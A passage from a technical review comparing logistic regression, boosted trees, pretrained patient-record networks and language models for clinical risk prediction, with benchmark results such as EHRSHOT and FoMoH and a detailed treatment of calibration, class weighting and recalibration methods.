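SARD is a transformer that first learns to reproduce the regression's predictions and then trains on the outcomes. It did best on death and readmission, and it outperformed the plain transformer, which skips the first step, on all three tasks. The other two networks scored below XGBoost on all three.

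XGBoost outscored the regression by 0.018 for death, which had about 37,000 events, and by 0.005 for readmission, which had 20,000. For dementia, which had fewer than 5,000 events, the regression scored slightly higher. Three tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but a flexible model plausibly needs many events before it improves on a simple one.

The models differed in their inputs as well as their type. SARD and the plain transformer received each patient's codes in time order, while the regression and XGBoost received yes-or-no columns for the past 30, 180 and 365 days. The extra detail about timing may have helped the networks. None of the models had laboratory results, and the team tested them only on patients from the same database.

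The networks' probabilities also had to be corrected, because the team had given rare events more influence in training by weighting each event by the ratio of non-events to events. At an event rate of 1%, this weight is 99, which turns a true risk of 1% into a prediction of about 50%. The team then recalibrated every model, including the regression and XGBoost, on separate patients. Afterwards, most models were well calibrated for most patients, but XGBoost still underestimated the risk of death, while the regression and SARD overestimated it.

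Fridgeirsson and Rijnbeek also took part in a larger study that tested models on other databases, *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction* (John, Kim and colleagues, 2024). The team trained LASSO regression, XGBoost, ResNet and a transformer on up to six databases and tested them on eleven in North America, Europe and Asia. The outcomes were dementia, lung cancer, and a bipolar disorder diagnosis in people already diagnosed with depression. All the models used the same flat table of age, sex, a comorbidity score, diagnoses and drugs.

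The four methods did not differ significantly in AUROC on patients from the database that supplied the training data. On other databases, both networks ranked significantly below the regression and XGBoost, which did not differ significantly from each other. The results for dementia show how much this ranking depended on the amount of training data. The AUROCs below, from a poster by John and colleagues, are for five sets of models tested on the same Dutch patients, none of whom were in the training data.

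| Training database | Dementia cases | Regression | XGBoost | ResNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean university hospital | 587 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Stanford | 2,209 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Columbia University, New York | 2,499 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| American insurance claims | 136,018 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| American health records | 306,923 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

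A regression trained on a few hundred Korean cases ranked the Dutch patients as well as any model trained on hundreds of thousands of American ones. Age is the main predictor of dementia, and a regression can learn its effect from little data. The networks needed far more cases to reach the same level. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain this, because the team tried 100 combinations of settings for each network and at most 18 for XGBoost.

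Calibration worsened on other databases for every method, and ResNet was the worst overall. But among models with an AUROC of at least 0.7, the four methods did not differ significantly. John and colleagues recommend regression or XGBoost for this kind of data. They note, though, that a flat table discards the order of events, which a transformer could use, and that pretraining on large record databases might help.

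### When the extra complexity pays

Boosted trees can improve on a regression when a combination of risk factors carries a different risk from what their separate effects imply. Suppose patients with neither heart failure nor kidney disease have a readmission risk of 5%, and each disease alone doubles the odds, raising the risk to 9.5%. A regression without an interaction term then predicts 17% for patients with both. If their true risk is 30%, a tree that splits on one disease and then the other can learn the higher risk, given enough such patients. If it is 17%, the regression's assumption is correct, and the tree will usually be less precise because it has to learn the combined effect from the data.

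Boosted trees can also benefit from thresholds and curves, and are more likely to do so in a table full of laboratory results and vital signs than in one full of codes. An analyst can also add known curves to the regression by hand. Only seven of the 71 studies in the 2019 review reported looking for such curves in their regressions, so regression may perform better than those comparisons suggest. Boosted trees are most useful when there are too many possible curves and interactions to check by hand, and enough events to learn them from.

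A penalised regression is often enough when most columns are yes-or-no codes, when events are few, or when one or two variables with steady effects dominate the risk. *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* is an example of the last case. Logistic regression, a random forest and two versions of boosted trees had nearly identical discrimination and calibration, and the paper's explanation is that age and body mass index were almost linearly related to the log-odds of high blood pressure.

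The choice of columns can also matter more than the choice of method. In *Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms for Predicting Hospital Readmissions*, a study of heart failure patients, the best AUROCs for 30-day readmission were 0.591 for XGBoost, 0.579 for logistic regression and 0.574 for a neural network. Changing only how the medical codes were converted into columns moved XGBoost's AUROC between 0.563 and 0.591, a wider range than the gap between the methods. A hospital team can fit a penalised regression to the same table in little extra time. If boosted trees lead by only 0.01, as in the Japanese hospitals, improving the columns may be a more useful next step than trying a more complex model.

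## EHRSHOT: event counts and boosted trees against pretrained patient-record models

The readmission models in the previous section all started from a table with one row per hospital stay. A patient-record foundation model is a neural network that instead processes a patient's record as a sequence of dated events and learns from millions of other patients' records before anyone gives it a prediction task. *EHRSHOT* (Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset from Stanford's hospitals for comparing the two approaches. The pretrained network won most of the original comparisons, but boosted trees have done better in later comparisons that gave them different input columns.

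### One history in two forms

Suppose Mrs Keller is going home after her pneumonia, and the hospital wants to estimate her risk of readmission within 30 days. A shortened version of her record has four entries:

- 500 days before discharge: type 2 diabetes (code E11.9)
- 50 days before: creatinine of 0.9 mg/dL
- 40 days before: prescription for ibuprofen
- 8 days before: creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL

The first approach counts how often each code occurs in chosen time windows, here the past year and all earlier years.

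| Column | Past year | Earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes without complications (E11.9) | 0 | 1 |
| Type 2 diabetes (E11) | 0 | 1 |
| Diabetes of any kind (E08–E13) | 0 | 1 |
| Creatinine test | 2 | 0 |
| Ibuprofen | 1 | 0 |

The second and third rows come from ontology expansion, which also counts each code under the broader categories above it. A rare code then adds to a column where many patients have counts.

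Swapping the two creatinine results changes none of the counts, but a doctor would treat the two histories as different patients. In the original, her kidney function worsened after she started ibuprofen, which can harm the kidneys, whereas in the new one it improved. Counting high and low results separately doesn't help, because each history has one of each. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) gives XGBoost laboratory results in this form, with one column for each test and range of values. A prescription from last week also counts the same as one from 11 months ago. An analyst can recover some of this information by adding columns for the latest creatinine and its change since the previous test, but has to choose which of the thousands of codes to do this for.

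The second approach keeps the events in order: diabetes, low creatinine, ibuprofen, high creatinine. Stanford's network, CLMBR-T-base (CLMBR for short), has 141 million weights. It divides the results of each laboratory test into ten ranges and treats each range as a separate code. At every event, it condenses the history so far into a list of 768 numbers, r. It also has a learned list e for each of 65,536 codes, and it predicts the next code in the record from the match between the two:

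P(next code is j) = exp(r · eⱼ) / Σₖ exp(r · eₖ)

Here r · eⱼ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights to make the code that came next more probable. Pretraining needs no outcome labels, so Wornow and colleagues could use the records of 2.57 million patients. It took about four days on one GPU.

For each prediction task, the team kept the network's weights fixed and fitted a logistic regression to the 768 numbers it produced for each patient at the time of prediction. LightGBM had only the labelled patients' event counts. If none of those patients took naproxen, a painkiller related to ibuprofen, LightGBM can learn nothing about naproxen unless a broader column covers both drugs. The network may already have learned from other patients that the two drugs occur in similar histories.

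### From one labelled case to all of them

EHRSHOT contains 41.6 million events from 6,739 patients and defines 15 tasks. Three concern hospital operations: a stay of at least seven days, readmission within 30 days, and transfer to intensive care. Five concern abnormal laboratory results, six concern a first diagnosis in the year after discharge, and one covers findings on chest X-rays. Wornow and colleagues trained each model on k cases with the outcome and k without it, raising k from 1 to 128, and then on the full training set. They chose each model's settings on a separate validation sample of the same size.

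With one case of each kind, neither model learned much. CLMBR had a higher average AUROC than LightGBM in all four groups up to k = 64, and its lead was generally largest between k = 8 and k = 128. Above k = 64, LightGBM overtook it on new diagnoses. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues, 2025) gives average AUROCs for the full training set, shown here with the number of positive training labels per task.

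| Task group | Positive training labels | CLMBR | Counts with LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital operations | 113 to 681 | 0.824 | 0.774 |
| Laboratory results | 1,065 to 20,181 | 0.832 | 0.728 |
| New diagnoses | 62 to 205 | 0.707 | 0.719 |
| Chest X-ray findings | 4,771 | 0.713 | 0.656 |

LightGBM's lead on new diagnoses is small, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap almost completely (0.669 to 0.768 for LightGBM and 0.667 to 0.746 for CLMBR). Wornow and colleagues suggest that CLMBR did worse there because predicting the next code is poor preparation for predicting an outcome up to a year away, and because a few specific codes may be enough to predict a disease, which suits trees.

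The gap between CLMBR and LightGBM is largest on the laboratory tasks, even though they have the most labels. The likely reason is that the counts given to LightGBM, as the paper describes them, recorded which tests a patient had but not the results, so LightGBM had to predict the next potassium result without the previous one. CLMBR was given the results, grouped into ten ranges. An experiment by Hegselmann and colleagues supports this explanation. They turned the records into text and processed them with a language model, which scored 0.865 on the laboratory tasks when the text included a summary of recent measurements and vital signs. Without that summary, it scored 0.714, slightly below LightGBM.

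Even the full training set is small for several tasks. It has 370 readmissions, compared with 23,108 in the Japanese study, so EHRSHOT cannot show how the models perform when a hospital has thousands of events to learn from. The benchmark also measures only how well models rank patients by risk. The team deliberately included more patients with rare outcomes, and pancreatic cancer followed 6% of the training discharges but only 2.5% of the test discharges. A hospital would need to recalibrate the resulting probabilities before using them.

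### A rerun with fewer, broader columns

Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025), in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, reran eight of the EHRSHOT tasks with a much smaller table. They grouped all diagnoses and drugs into 388 broad categories, such as "ischaemic heart diseases" and "beta blockers", and counted each category separately for the past year and for the time before it, which gave 776 columns. They trained LightGBM and TabPFN, the network pretrained on simulated tables, on these counts.

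They also tested a pipeline of language models. In its best version, Qwen2.5-14B summarised each patient's history for the prediction task, and a smaller language model classified the summary. The table shows AUROCs when each patient contributes only the earliest labelled visit. For CLMBR, it shows the result from the better of two classifiers.

| Outcome | LightGBM on counts | TabPFN on counts | CLMBR | Language-model pipeline |
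|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay | 0.805 | 0.816 | 0.795 | 0.811 |
| Intensive care | 0.844 | 0.838 | 0.825 | 0.844 |
| Readmission | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.696 | 0.776 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.882 | 0.917 | 0.859 | 0.861 |
| Hypertension | 0.723 | 0.729 | 0.703 | 0.682 |
| Heart attack | 0.766 | 0.759 | 0.718 | 0.770 |
| High blood lipids | 0.729 | 0.732 | 0.707 | 0.713 |
| Lupus | 0.669 | 0.704 | 0.719 | 0.837 |

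LightGBM did better than CLMBR on every outcome except lupus, including the three operational tasks on which CLMBR had led in 2023. TabPFN beat LightGBM on five of the eight outcomes, as might be expected with so few training patients. The lupus results are unreliable because only 19 patients in EHRSHOT's test set received that diagnosis.

The broader categories probably helped the count models, since using them improved the results on every task. But Gao and colleagues also used CLMBR differently, fitting LightGBM or TabPFN to its 768 numbers, whereas the original study used logistic regression. Each of these numbers can mix information about many diagnoses and drugs, much like the rotated columns that made trees perform poorly in the 45-dataset experiment. For intensive care, CLMBR scored 0.746 with LightGBM and 0.825 with TabPFN, and logistic regression might have done better still. The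 count models might also have improved with laboratory results, vital signs and procedures, which they lacked.

When Gao and colleagues used each patient's latest visit instead, CLMBR did best on long stays, and the count models did better by AUROC in four of the six remaining comparisons. They excluded readmission because it was too rare in this version. The longer histories may have helped CLMBR. On the four tasks they examined more closely, LightGBM's five most influential columns all came from the past year, so the exact order of older events may add little for these outcomes.

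### Larger samples at Columbia

Pretrained models have a stronger result in a Columbia University benchmark when labels are plentiful. For *FoMoH* (2025), Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues pretrained six networks of about 120 million weights each on records from Columbia's medical centre, whose database covers about 5.3 million patients with usable records. The 14 tasks were to predict death in hospital, readmission, long stays and 11 diseases. The team kept the natural event rates and used up to 100,000 labelled cases for training.

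The baseline was the best of several conventional models, each of which applied logistic regression, LightGBM or XGBoost to event counts or summaries over time windows. The table shows average ranks (1 is best) among eight entries for the baseline and the top three pretrained networks. The few-label columns show results with 100 training cases.

| Model | AUROC, many labels | Brier score, many labels | AUROC, few labels | Brier score, few labels |
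|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEHR-GPT | 2.07 | 3.07 | 2.50 | 3.43 |
| MOTOR | 2.57 | 2.93 | 3.21 | 4.71 |
| Best conventional model | 3.43 | 3.07 | 4.64 | 1.79 |
| Mamba | 3.79 | 3.57 | 5.14 | 5.07 |

The two leading networks, CEHR-GPT and MOTOR, model time explicitly. CEHR-GPT inserts markers for the number of days between visits, and MOTOR is trained to predict the time until each of more than 8,000 codes appears. CEHR-GPT was among the top two networks even though it used no laboratory results. The conventional models often beat every network on rare conditions, possibly because pretraining included few examples of the relevant codes. MOTOR, for example, was the best model for readmission but one of the worst for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia.

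The baseline ranked first on Brier score with few labels, but this may not mean much, since even a constant prediction scores well when events are rare. The same baseline ranked only fifth by AUROC. The conventional models also had some of the largest performance gaps between patients who used a lot of health care and those who used little. A patient with few visits has a row of event counts that is mostly zeros, and a network pretrained on other patients' records may get more from the few events available.

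Ranks do not show how large the differences are. Pang and colleagues also fitted only a logistic regression to each network's output, and adjusting the whole network to each task could change the order. They found that a network pretrained at Stanford was less accurate at Columbia, which a later section on other hospitals discusses.

Newer pretrained models continue to do well with few labels. *EHR Representation Learning with Multi-Granularity Cauchy-Schwarz Contrastive Learning* (2026) introduces EHR-CSS, whose AUROC on EHRSHOT's intensive-care task rose from 0.682 at k = 1 to 0.868 at k = 8 and 0.913 at k = 24. Zhang (2026), in *Bridging the EHR Divide*, pretrained networks on Taiwanese insurance records and adapted them to EHRSHOT. At k = 16, they had a larger area under the precision-recall curve than the best published baseline for all five diseases tested, but the lead shrank or reversed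 for some diseases as the number of labels grew. Only the Stanford labels were few in Zhang's study, because a separate network had been pretrained for each disease on Taiwanese patients whose outcomes were already known.

### Asking a language model for the risk

General language models can predict risk without local training. Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) report an early test in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the columns for 1,500 patients from each of two datasets and asked for a prediction and its probability. The two tasks were to predict discharge within 24 hours from Vanderbilt's hospital and transfer from a Boston emergency department to intensive care. They trained CatBoost on the local data with default settings.

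| Model | Discharge: AUROC | Discharge: Brier score | Intensive care: AUROC | Intensive care: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |

Adding five similar patients with known outcomes to the prompt raised GPT-4's AUROCs only to 0.638 and 0.610. The Vanderbilt comparison somewhat favoured CatBoost, because the team had used CatBoost to choose the 15 most useful columns about staff activity in the record system, but the gap is far too large for this advantage to explain all of it. Both language models are now obsolete, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

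In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, on structured records. For death in hospital in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database, the best language-model result they highlight was an AUROC of 0.860, from GPT-4o with a detailed prompt that included examples. Without the examples, it scored 0.762. The best conventional model trained on only ten cases, a sequence network called AdaCare, reached 0.800, and it reached 0.943 when trained on all the data. For readmission, GPT-5 scored 0.657 and a fully trained recurrent network scored 0.825.

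A language model is therefore a plausible option when a hospital has almost no past cases, as with a new disease. When the hospital has a large training set, local training is clearly better in these tests. The language models did better with doctors' notes, which contain information that a table of codes and measurements leaves out. DeepSeek-R1 predicted death from notes written in the first 24 hours with an AUROC of 0.908, compared with 0.880 for the best of the smaller language models trained for the task.

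Hegselmann and colleagues used a language model only to convert each written-out record into a list of numbers, then fitted a logistic regression to the labelled patients, rather than prompting the language model to do the whole calculation. With the full EHRSHOT training set, this approach averaged 0.755 across the four task groups, between LightGBM on counts (0.719) and CLMBR (0.769). Combining the language model's numbers with CLMBR's raised the average to 0.786, so each contained predictive information that the other lacked. The language model did better with text covering only the last month than with a longer history.

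### Intensive care and raw signals

Intensive-care monitors and laboratories produce many measurements per patient. A sequence network should have an advantage on this data because how these measurements change over hours can matter more than how often staff took them. In Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, AdaCare and a similar network, AICare, did best on most structured-data tasks when trained on all the data, ahead of conventional methods including CatBoost.

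*Cross-Representation Benchmarking in Time-Series Electronic Health Records for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) found the opposite for networks that used an hourly grid. It compared three kinds of model on MIMIC-IV intensive-care stays and two EHRSHOT tasks. The table shows AUROCs with the full training data and, for the hourly networks, includes only the best of four on each task.

| Task | Best hourly network | Counts with XGBoost | CLMBR |
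|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.806 | 0.830 | 0.857 |
| 25 acute conditions, average | 0.700 | 0.848 | 0.782 |
| Readmission | 0.666 | 0.685 | 0.691 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.636 | 0.781 | 0.706 |

The hourly networks received much less information than the other models. The team removed measurements that were missing in more than 90% of hours and filled the remaining gaps. A blood test done twice in 24 hours is missing in 92% of those hours, so this rule could remove many routine laboratory tests. Filling the gaps also hides when staff ordered a test. The results are therefore better evidence about the hourly grid than about sequence networks in general. CLMBR's results are also somewhat erratic, since its AUROC for readmission was higher at k = 16 (0.736) than with all the labels (0.691).

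Other sequence networks avoid the grid by working directly with measurements taken at irregular times. *TRIAGE* (2026) compares several of these with language models on five medical datasets. Without task-specific training, GPT-5.1 scored below GRU-D, an established recurrent network, by 7 points of precision-recall area on one dataset and 47 on another. The paper's own system, a language model trained for the task, averaged 57.4 points, compared with 55.5 for GRU-D. Its probabilities were poorly calibrated after the first stage of training, with an average error of 0.180, but a second stage using reinforcement learning reduced the error to 0.038.

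Raw signals, such as the voltage trace of an electrocardiogram (ECG), are harder still to turn into columns by hand. A heartbeat can occur at any point in the recording, so a tree that splits on the voltage at one instant would learn little. But the ECG machine's software already measures the useful features. *Comparing Tree-Based, MLP, and CNN Models for ECG-Based Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction*, by Ahola, Vehkaoja and Hernesniemi, used 460,154 recordings from 22,482 patients to predict sudden cardiac death within two years. With the software's measurements as inputs, XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.796, LightGBM 0.789 and a plain network 0.792. A network trained on the raw traces reached only 0.764. The data included 1,045 deaths, which may have been too few for that network to learn better features than the ones engineers had built into the software.

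### How much the columns contribute

In the ECG comparison, a plain network did about as well as boosted trees when given the same measurements, and changing the input mattered more than changing the model. The pattern is similar on EHRSHOT, where Wornow and colleagues also trained logistic regression and random forests on their expanded counts, and both performed roughly as well as LightGBM. Much of the boosted-tree baseline's strength on that benchmark came from the counts and the medical categories used to build them.

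Better features can also help trees more than they help other models. In *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (2026), adding information from medical ontologies raised LightGBM's AUROC for readmission by 0.028, to 0.741, the best of 18 combinations of model and feature set. The same change slightly lowered a graph neural network's AUROC, from 0.727 to 0.724. LightGBM's gain is larger than boosted trees' lead over logistic regression in any of the Japanese comparisons.

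Designing good columns takes time from people who understand both the disease and the hospital's records. Pretraining saves some of that work, but it requires a very large collection of records or a suitable model from another hospital. AI agents that write and run their own code may become a third option. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted EHRSHOT in *HealthAgentBench* so that an agent has to explore the patient database, choose a method, train a model and submit predictions. They tested three GPT and three Claude models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 75 healthcare tasks. The best agent completed 57.3% of them, and predicting events from patient records was among the easier categories. Such an agent could try many more versions of the columns than a hospital analyst has time for, but each additional trial increases the risk of choosing one that did well on the validation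 patients by chance.

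## A simulation with known true risks: are the probabilities correct?

Most of the comparisons so far scored how well a model ranks patients. A ward that responds to every patient with a predicted risk above 30% also needs that percentage to be correct. Boosted trees minimise the log-loss, which is lowest when every predicted risk equals the true one, so in principle training should push the predicted risks towards the true ones. In practice, the number of trees, the weights given to events and the make-up of the training sample can distort the predictions.

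### Too many trees or too few

With enough trees, a model can isolate nearly every training patient, and fitting their outcomes pushes their predicted risks towards 0% or 100%. New patients who resemble them then get extreme predictions too, and the calibration slope falls below 1.

In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) measured this effect on five public datasets, using scikit-learn's boosting method modelled on LightGBM. Expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk across ten bands of predictions, rose from 0.061 with 10 rounds of boosting to 0.125 with 500. In a random forest, it fell from 0.062 with 5 trees to 0.024 with 300. None of the datasets had more than 8,000 rows. A large hospital dataset should allow more rounds before the predicted risks become too extreme.

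Stopping too soon has the opposite effect, because the scores have not moved far enough from the average. Suppose half of the patients have a true risk of 5% and half 20%, so the starting risk is 12.5%. If training stops when the scores have covered 60% of the distance to the right values, the model predicts 7.3% and 16.7%. The slope is 1.67, which is above 1 because the true risks are further apart than the predicted ones. Early stopping usually avoids an error this large if it tracks the log-loss on validation patients. If it tracks the AUROC, it can stop when the ranking is good but the spread of the predicted risks is wrong.

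In work dating from 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012, *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*) found a different distortion, in which boosted trees predicted too few risks near 0 and 1. They used AdaBoost and treated the weighted share of trees voting for the event as its probability. AdaBoost concentrates on borderline cases and gives less weight to easy ones, which pulls the predicted risks for easy cases towards the middle. This result does not apply to LightGBM, XGBoost or CatBoost with their usual log-loss.

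The same study tried boosting full decision trees with the log-loss. The trees soon separated the two classes in the training data, and the predictions moved towards 0 and 1. Over eight problems, the average log-loss on new cases was 0.499, compared with 0.380 for AdaBoost after Platt scaling, a correction described below. The shift towards 0 and 1 is relevant to LightGBM, but its size probably is not, because Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana limited overfitting by varying the number of rounds, whereas LightGBM also has a small learning rate and limits on its leaves.

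Recent clinical models show smaller errors in both directions. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained published models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. The five gradient-boosted models, which included XGBoost and CatBoost, had slopes of 0.87, 0.96, 0.96, 1.03 and 1.19 when trained on the original data. The lowest slope came from a model of death in intensive care, and the highest from a sepsis model with only three predictors: age, sex and the number of sepsis episodes.

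### Weighting the events

When events are rare, many analysts give them more weight in training. Suppose 100 patients fall in one leaf and 5 of them have the event, so the true risk is 5%. With a weight of 19, each event counts 19 times. The best prediction p is the one at which the weighted gradients add up to zero:

5 × 19 × (p − 1) + 95 × p = 0

Since 5 × 19 is also 95, the solution is p = 0.5. The model predicts 50% for patients whose true risk is 5%. In general, a weight of w multiplies the odds by w:

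p / (1 − p) = w × q / (1 − q)

Here q is the true risk. With w = 19, a true risk of 1% becomes 16% and a true risk of 20% becomes 83%. The order of the patients stays the same, so checking the AUROC would not reveal this change. An analyst who knows the weight can undo it by dividing the predicted odds by 19.

Copying the events until they are as numerous as the non-events should have the same effect as weighting them. Discarding non-events at random should too, but it loses data. Andersen and colleagues tried both methods on every dataset. The table shows two of their boosted models. An intercept of 0 is correct, and a negative intercept means the predicted risks are too high.

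| Model and event rate | Training data | AUROC | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed diabetes, 4.0% | Original | 0.83 | −0.20 | 0.96 |
| | Events copied | 0.83 | −3.27 | 0.87 |
| | Non-events discarded | 0.83 | −3.42 | 0.82 |
| Death in intensive care within 48 hours, 4.6% | Original | 0.89 | −0.05 | 0.87 |
| | Events copied | 0.88 | −0.91 | 0.66 |
| | Non-events discarded | 0.88 | −3.16 | 0.91 |

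For diabetes, balancing the classes means counting each event 24 times, so the formula predicts that the intercept will fall by the natural logarithm of 24, which is 3.18. Copying events lowered it by 3.07, close to the prediction. For death in intensive care, the formula predicts a fall of 3.03. Discarding non-events lowered the intercept by 3.11, but copying events lowered it by only 0.86.

Overfitting is a likely reason for the difference. If a leaf contains only one patient, who had the event, the model predicts a risk near 100% whether or not that patient is copied 20 times. Weights change a leaf's prediction only if it contains patients with and without the event. The slope of 0.66 suggests that the intensive-care model had partly memorised the copied patients. Overfitting may also explain why class weights hardly changed the calibration error in Liu's tests, where it averaged 0.052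 without weights and 0.058 with them. The weights were also small in four of those five datasets, because events made up at least 23% of the rows. This result therefore doesn't show that weighting is safe for rare events.

Weighting and resampling also bring little benefit. Across all their models, Andersen and colleagues found median changes in AUROC between −0.002 and −0.01. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from simulated logistic regressions in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022). A team that wants to catch more events can lower the alert threshold instead. An alert at 5% from an unweighted model is equivalent to an alert at 50% from the model with a weight of 19, and the unweighted percentage can still be read as the patient's risk.

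In a Vietnamese hospital study, *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure*, the models predicted odds of death roughly three to seven times too high after aggressive correction for rare events (calibration intercepts between −1.00 and −1.91). CatBoost had the best Brier score, 0.085, which was slightly worse than the 0.083 that predicting the average risk for everyone would have scored. The test set had only 13 deaths, so the exact figures are uncertain, but all the models overestimated the risk.

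### Three ways to correct a finished model

Recalibration adjusts the model's predictions without changing the trees, using patients whose outcomes are known and who were not in the training data. Training patients are unsuitable because an overfitted model appears much more accurate on them than it is on new patients.

**Platt scaling** passes the model's score F through an S-shaped curve:

new risk = 1 / (1 + e^(A × F + B))

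The analyst chooses A and B to minimise the log-loss on the calibration patients. John Platt's original method also replaces the targets 1 and 0 with numbers slightly inside that range, which prevents a small sample from producing extreme values. With 50 events and 950 non-events, for example, the targets are 51/52 and 1/952.

**Logistic recalibration** fits a regression to the log-odds of the predicted risk p:

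log(new risk / (1 − new risk)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

LightGBM's score is the log-odds, so logistic recalibration fits the same curve as Platt scaling, with a = −B and b = −A. Machine-learning researchers usually call it Platt scaling and apply it as the last step of training, while medical statisticians usually call it logistic recalibration and apply it to patients from the place where the model will run. In the example of early stopping, a = 1.30 and b = 1.67 turn the predictions of 7.3% and 16.7% back into 5% and 20%. A simpler version fixes b at 1 and adjusts only a, which corrects the average risk but not the spread.

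**Isotonic regression** assumes only that the new risk never falls as the old one rises. It looks for the non-decreasing function m that minimises this sum over the calibration patients:

Σ (yᵢ − m(pᵢ))²

The usual algorithm sorts the patients by predicted risk and averages neighbouring outcomes that are in the wrong order. Among Model A's eight patients from the beginning of the report, the five with the lowest risks stayed well, so their new risk is 0%. The patient at 35% had the event and the one at 40% did not, so both get 50%. The patient at 45% had the event and gets 100%. The method can fit any rising curve, but in a small sample it also fits random variation in the outcomes.

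Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana varied the calibration sample from 32 to 8,192 cases and found that Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression below about 2,000 cases. They were correcting AdaBoost, whose errors are S-shaped, so the threshold may differ for LightGBM. Both methods can do harm when the original probabilities are already good. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) found that they can systematically worsen the probabilities of strong modern models for tabular data.

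### When the event rate changes

Suppose a model comes from a hospital where 10% of patients have the event, and the rate then falls to 5%. If π₀ is the old rate and π₁ the new one, a standard correction multiplies the predicted odds by the ratio of the two event odds:

new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

For a patient with a predicted risk of 20%, the old odds are 0.25. The ratio of the new to the old overall event odds is 0.0526 / 0.1111, or 0.474, so the patient's new odds are 0.118 and the new risk is 10.6%. The correction requires only the two event rates, not individual outcomes.

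The correction assumes that patients with the event look the same as before, as do patients without it, and that only their proportions have changed. Randomly discarding non-events from a training set changes the data in this way. In a hospital, the assumption may fail. If the event rate halves because the hospital now admits younger patients, and age is a column in the model, the model already gives these patients lower risks. The correction would then lower them a second time, even though a patient with the same column values as before may still have a risk of 20%.

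The assumption also fails for SMOTE, a popular way of balancing classes that creates new events by interpolating between real ones. This changes what the events look like as well as how many there are. In Liu's tests of boosted trees trained with SMOTE, the formula raised the calibration error from 0.090 to 0.096, while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.026.

In *A Domain-Structured Ensemble Framework for Perioperative Outcome Prediction*, Shukla and Barboi (2026) applied the formula to LightGBM. They trained three LightGBM models on 2,693 surgical cases with delirium (acute confusion) after the operation and 2,693 without it, then combined the predictions in a logistic regression. The combined model had a slope of 1.035, but only at the artificial event rate of 50%. In a hospital where 10% of patients develop delirium, the formula turns a predicted 50% into 10%. The team had matched the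 two groups on age, sex, race and year of surgery, so the patients without delirium were not typical of everyone without it, and the model could not learn the full effect of age. The formula cannot restore that effect, so the corrected risks would still need to be checked on ordinary surgical patients.

### Simulated patients with known risks

In real data, a patient's true risk is unknown. A patient with a 20% risk either has the event or does not, so researchers have to judge calibration by averaging outcomes over many patients, which gives a noisy answer. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, avoided this problem by simulating patients from known rules. On 8 October 2026, before the main run, Ebrahim registered the design and the criteria for comparing models.

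The 48 core scenarios had eight columns, six of them numeric and two yes-or-no. In the simplest scenarios, the true log-odds were α + κL, where

L = 1.0x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 0.6x₃ + 0.4x₄ + 0.2x₅ + 0.5x₇ + 0.3x₈

The sixth column was noise. The program calculated each patient's true risk and drew the outcome at random with that probability. Other scenarios added curves or interactions, or changed the function that turns the score into a risk. Ebrahim combined these four kinds of rule with event rates of 3%, 10% and 30% and with training samples of 200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 patients. Ten more scenarios tested difficult features such as extreme values and 22 extra noise columns. A further 1,000 designs had randomly chosen settings, with 4 to 30 columns and up to 4,000 patients.

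The study compared three pretrained models (TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2) with five established methods, which included ordinary logistic regression, ridge regression and a regression with smooth curves. The reference method, FLIC, is a logistic regression for small samples. It limits the size of the weights, then resets the intercept so that the average prediction equals the event rate in the training data.

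The fifth model was LightGBM with Platt scaling. For each simulated sample, five-fold cross-validation selected the number of leaves (7, 15 or 31) and the minimum number of patients per leaf (10 or 30). The learning rate was 0.05, and training stopped after 50 rounds without improvement. Platt scaling used predictions for the patients held out in each fold. The study also scored LightGBM's raw probabilities. No model used class weights.

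### How often 3,000 patients were enough

Ebrahim called a model weakly calibrated if its average predicted risk was within one percentage point of the truth, its intercept was between −0.1 and 0.1, and its slope was between 0.9 and 1.1. At an event rate of 3%, the average had to be within 0.3 points. The table shows how often a training sample of 3,000 patients produced such a model. The ranges cover the four kinds of rule.

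| Model | 3% event rate | 10% event rate | 30% event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | 35–50% | 63–78% | 75–83% |
| TabICLv2 | 1–3% | 8–13% | 29–39% |
| LightGBM, raw or with Platt scaling | at most 50% | below 80% | below 80% for at least three of the four rules |

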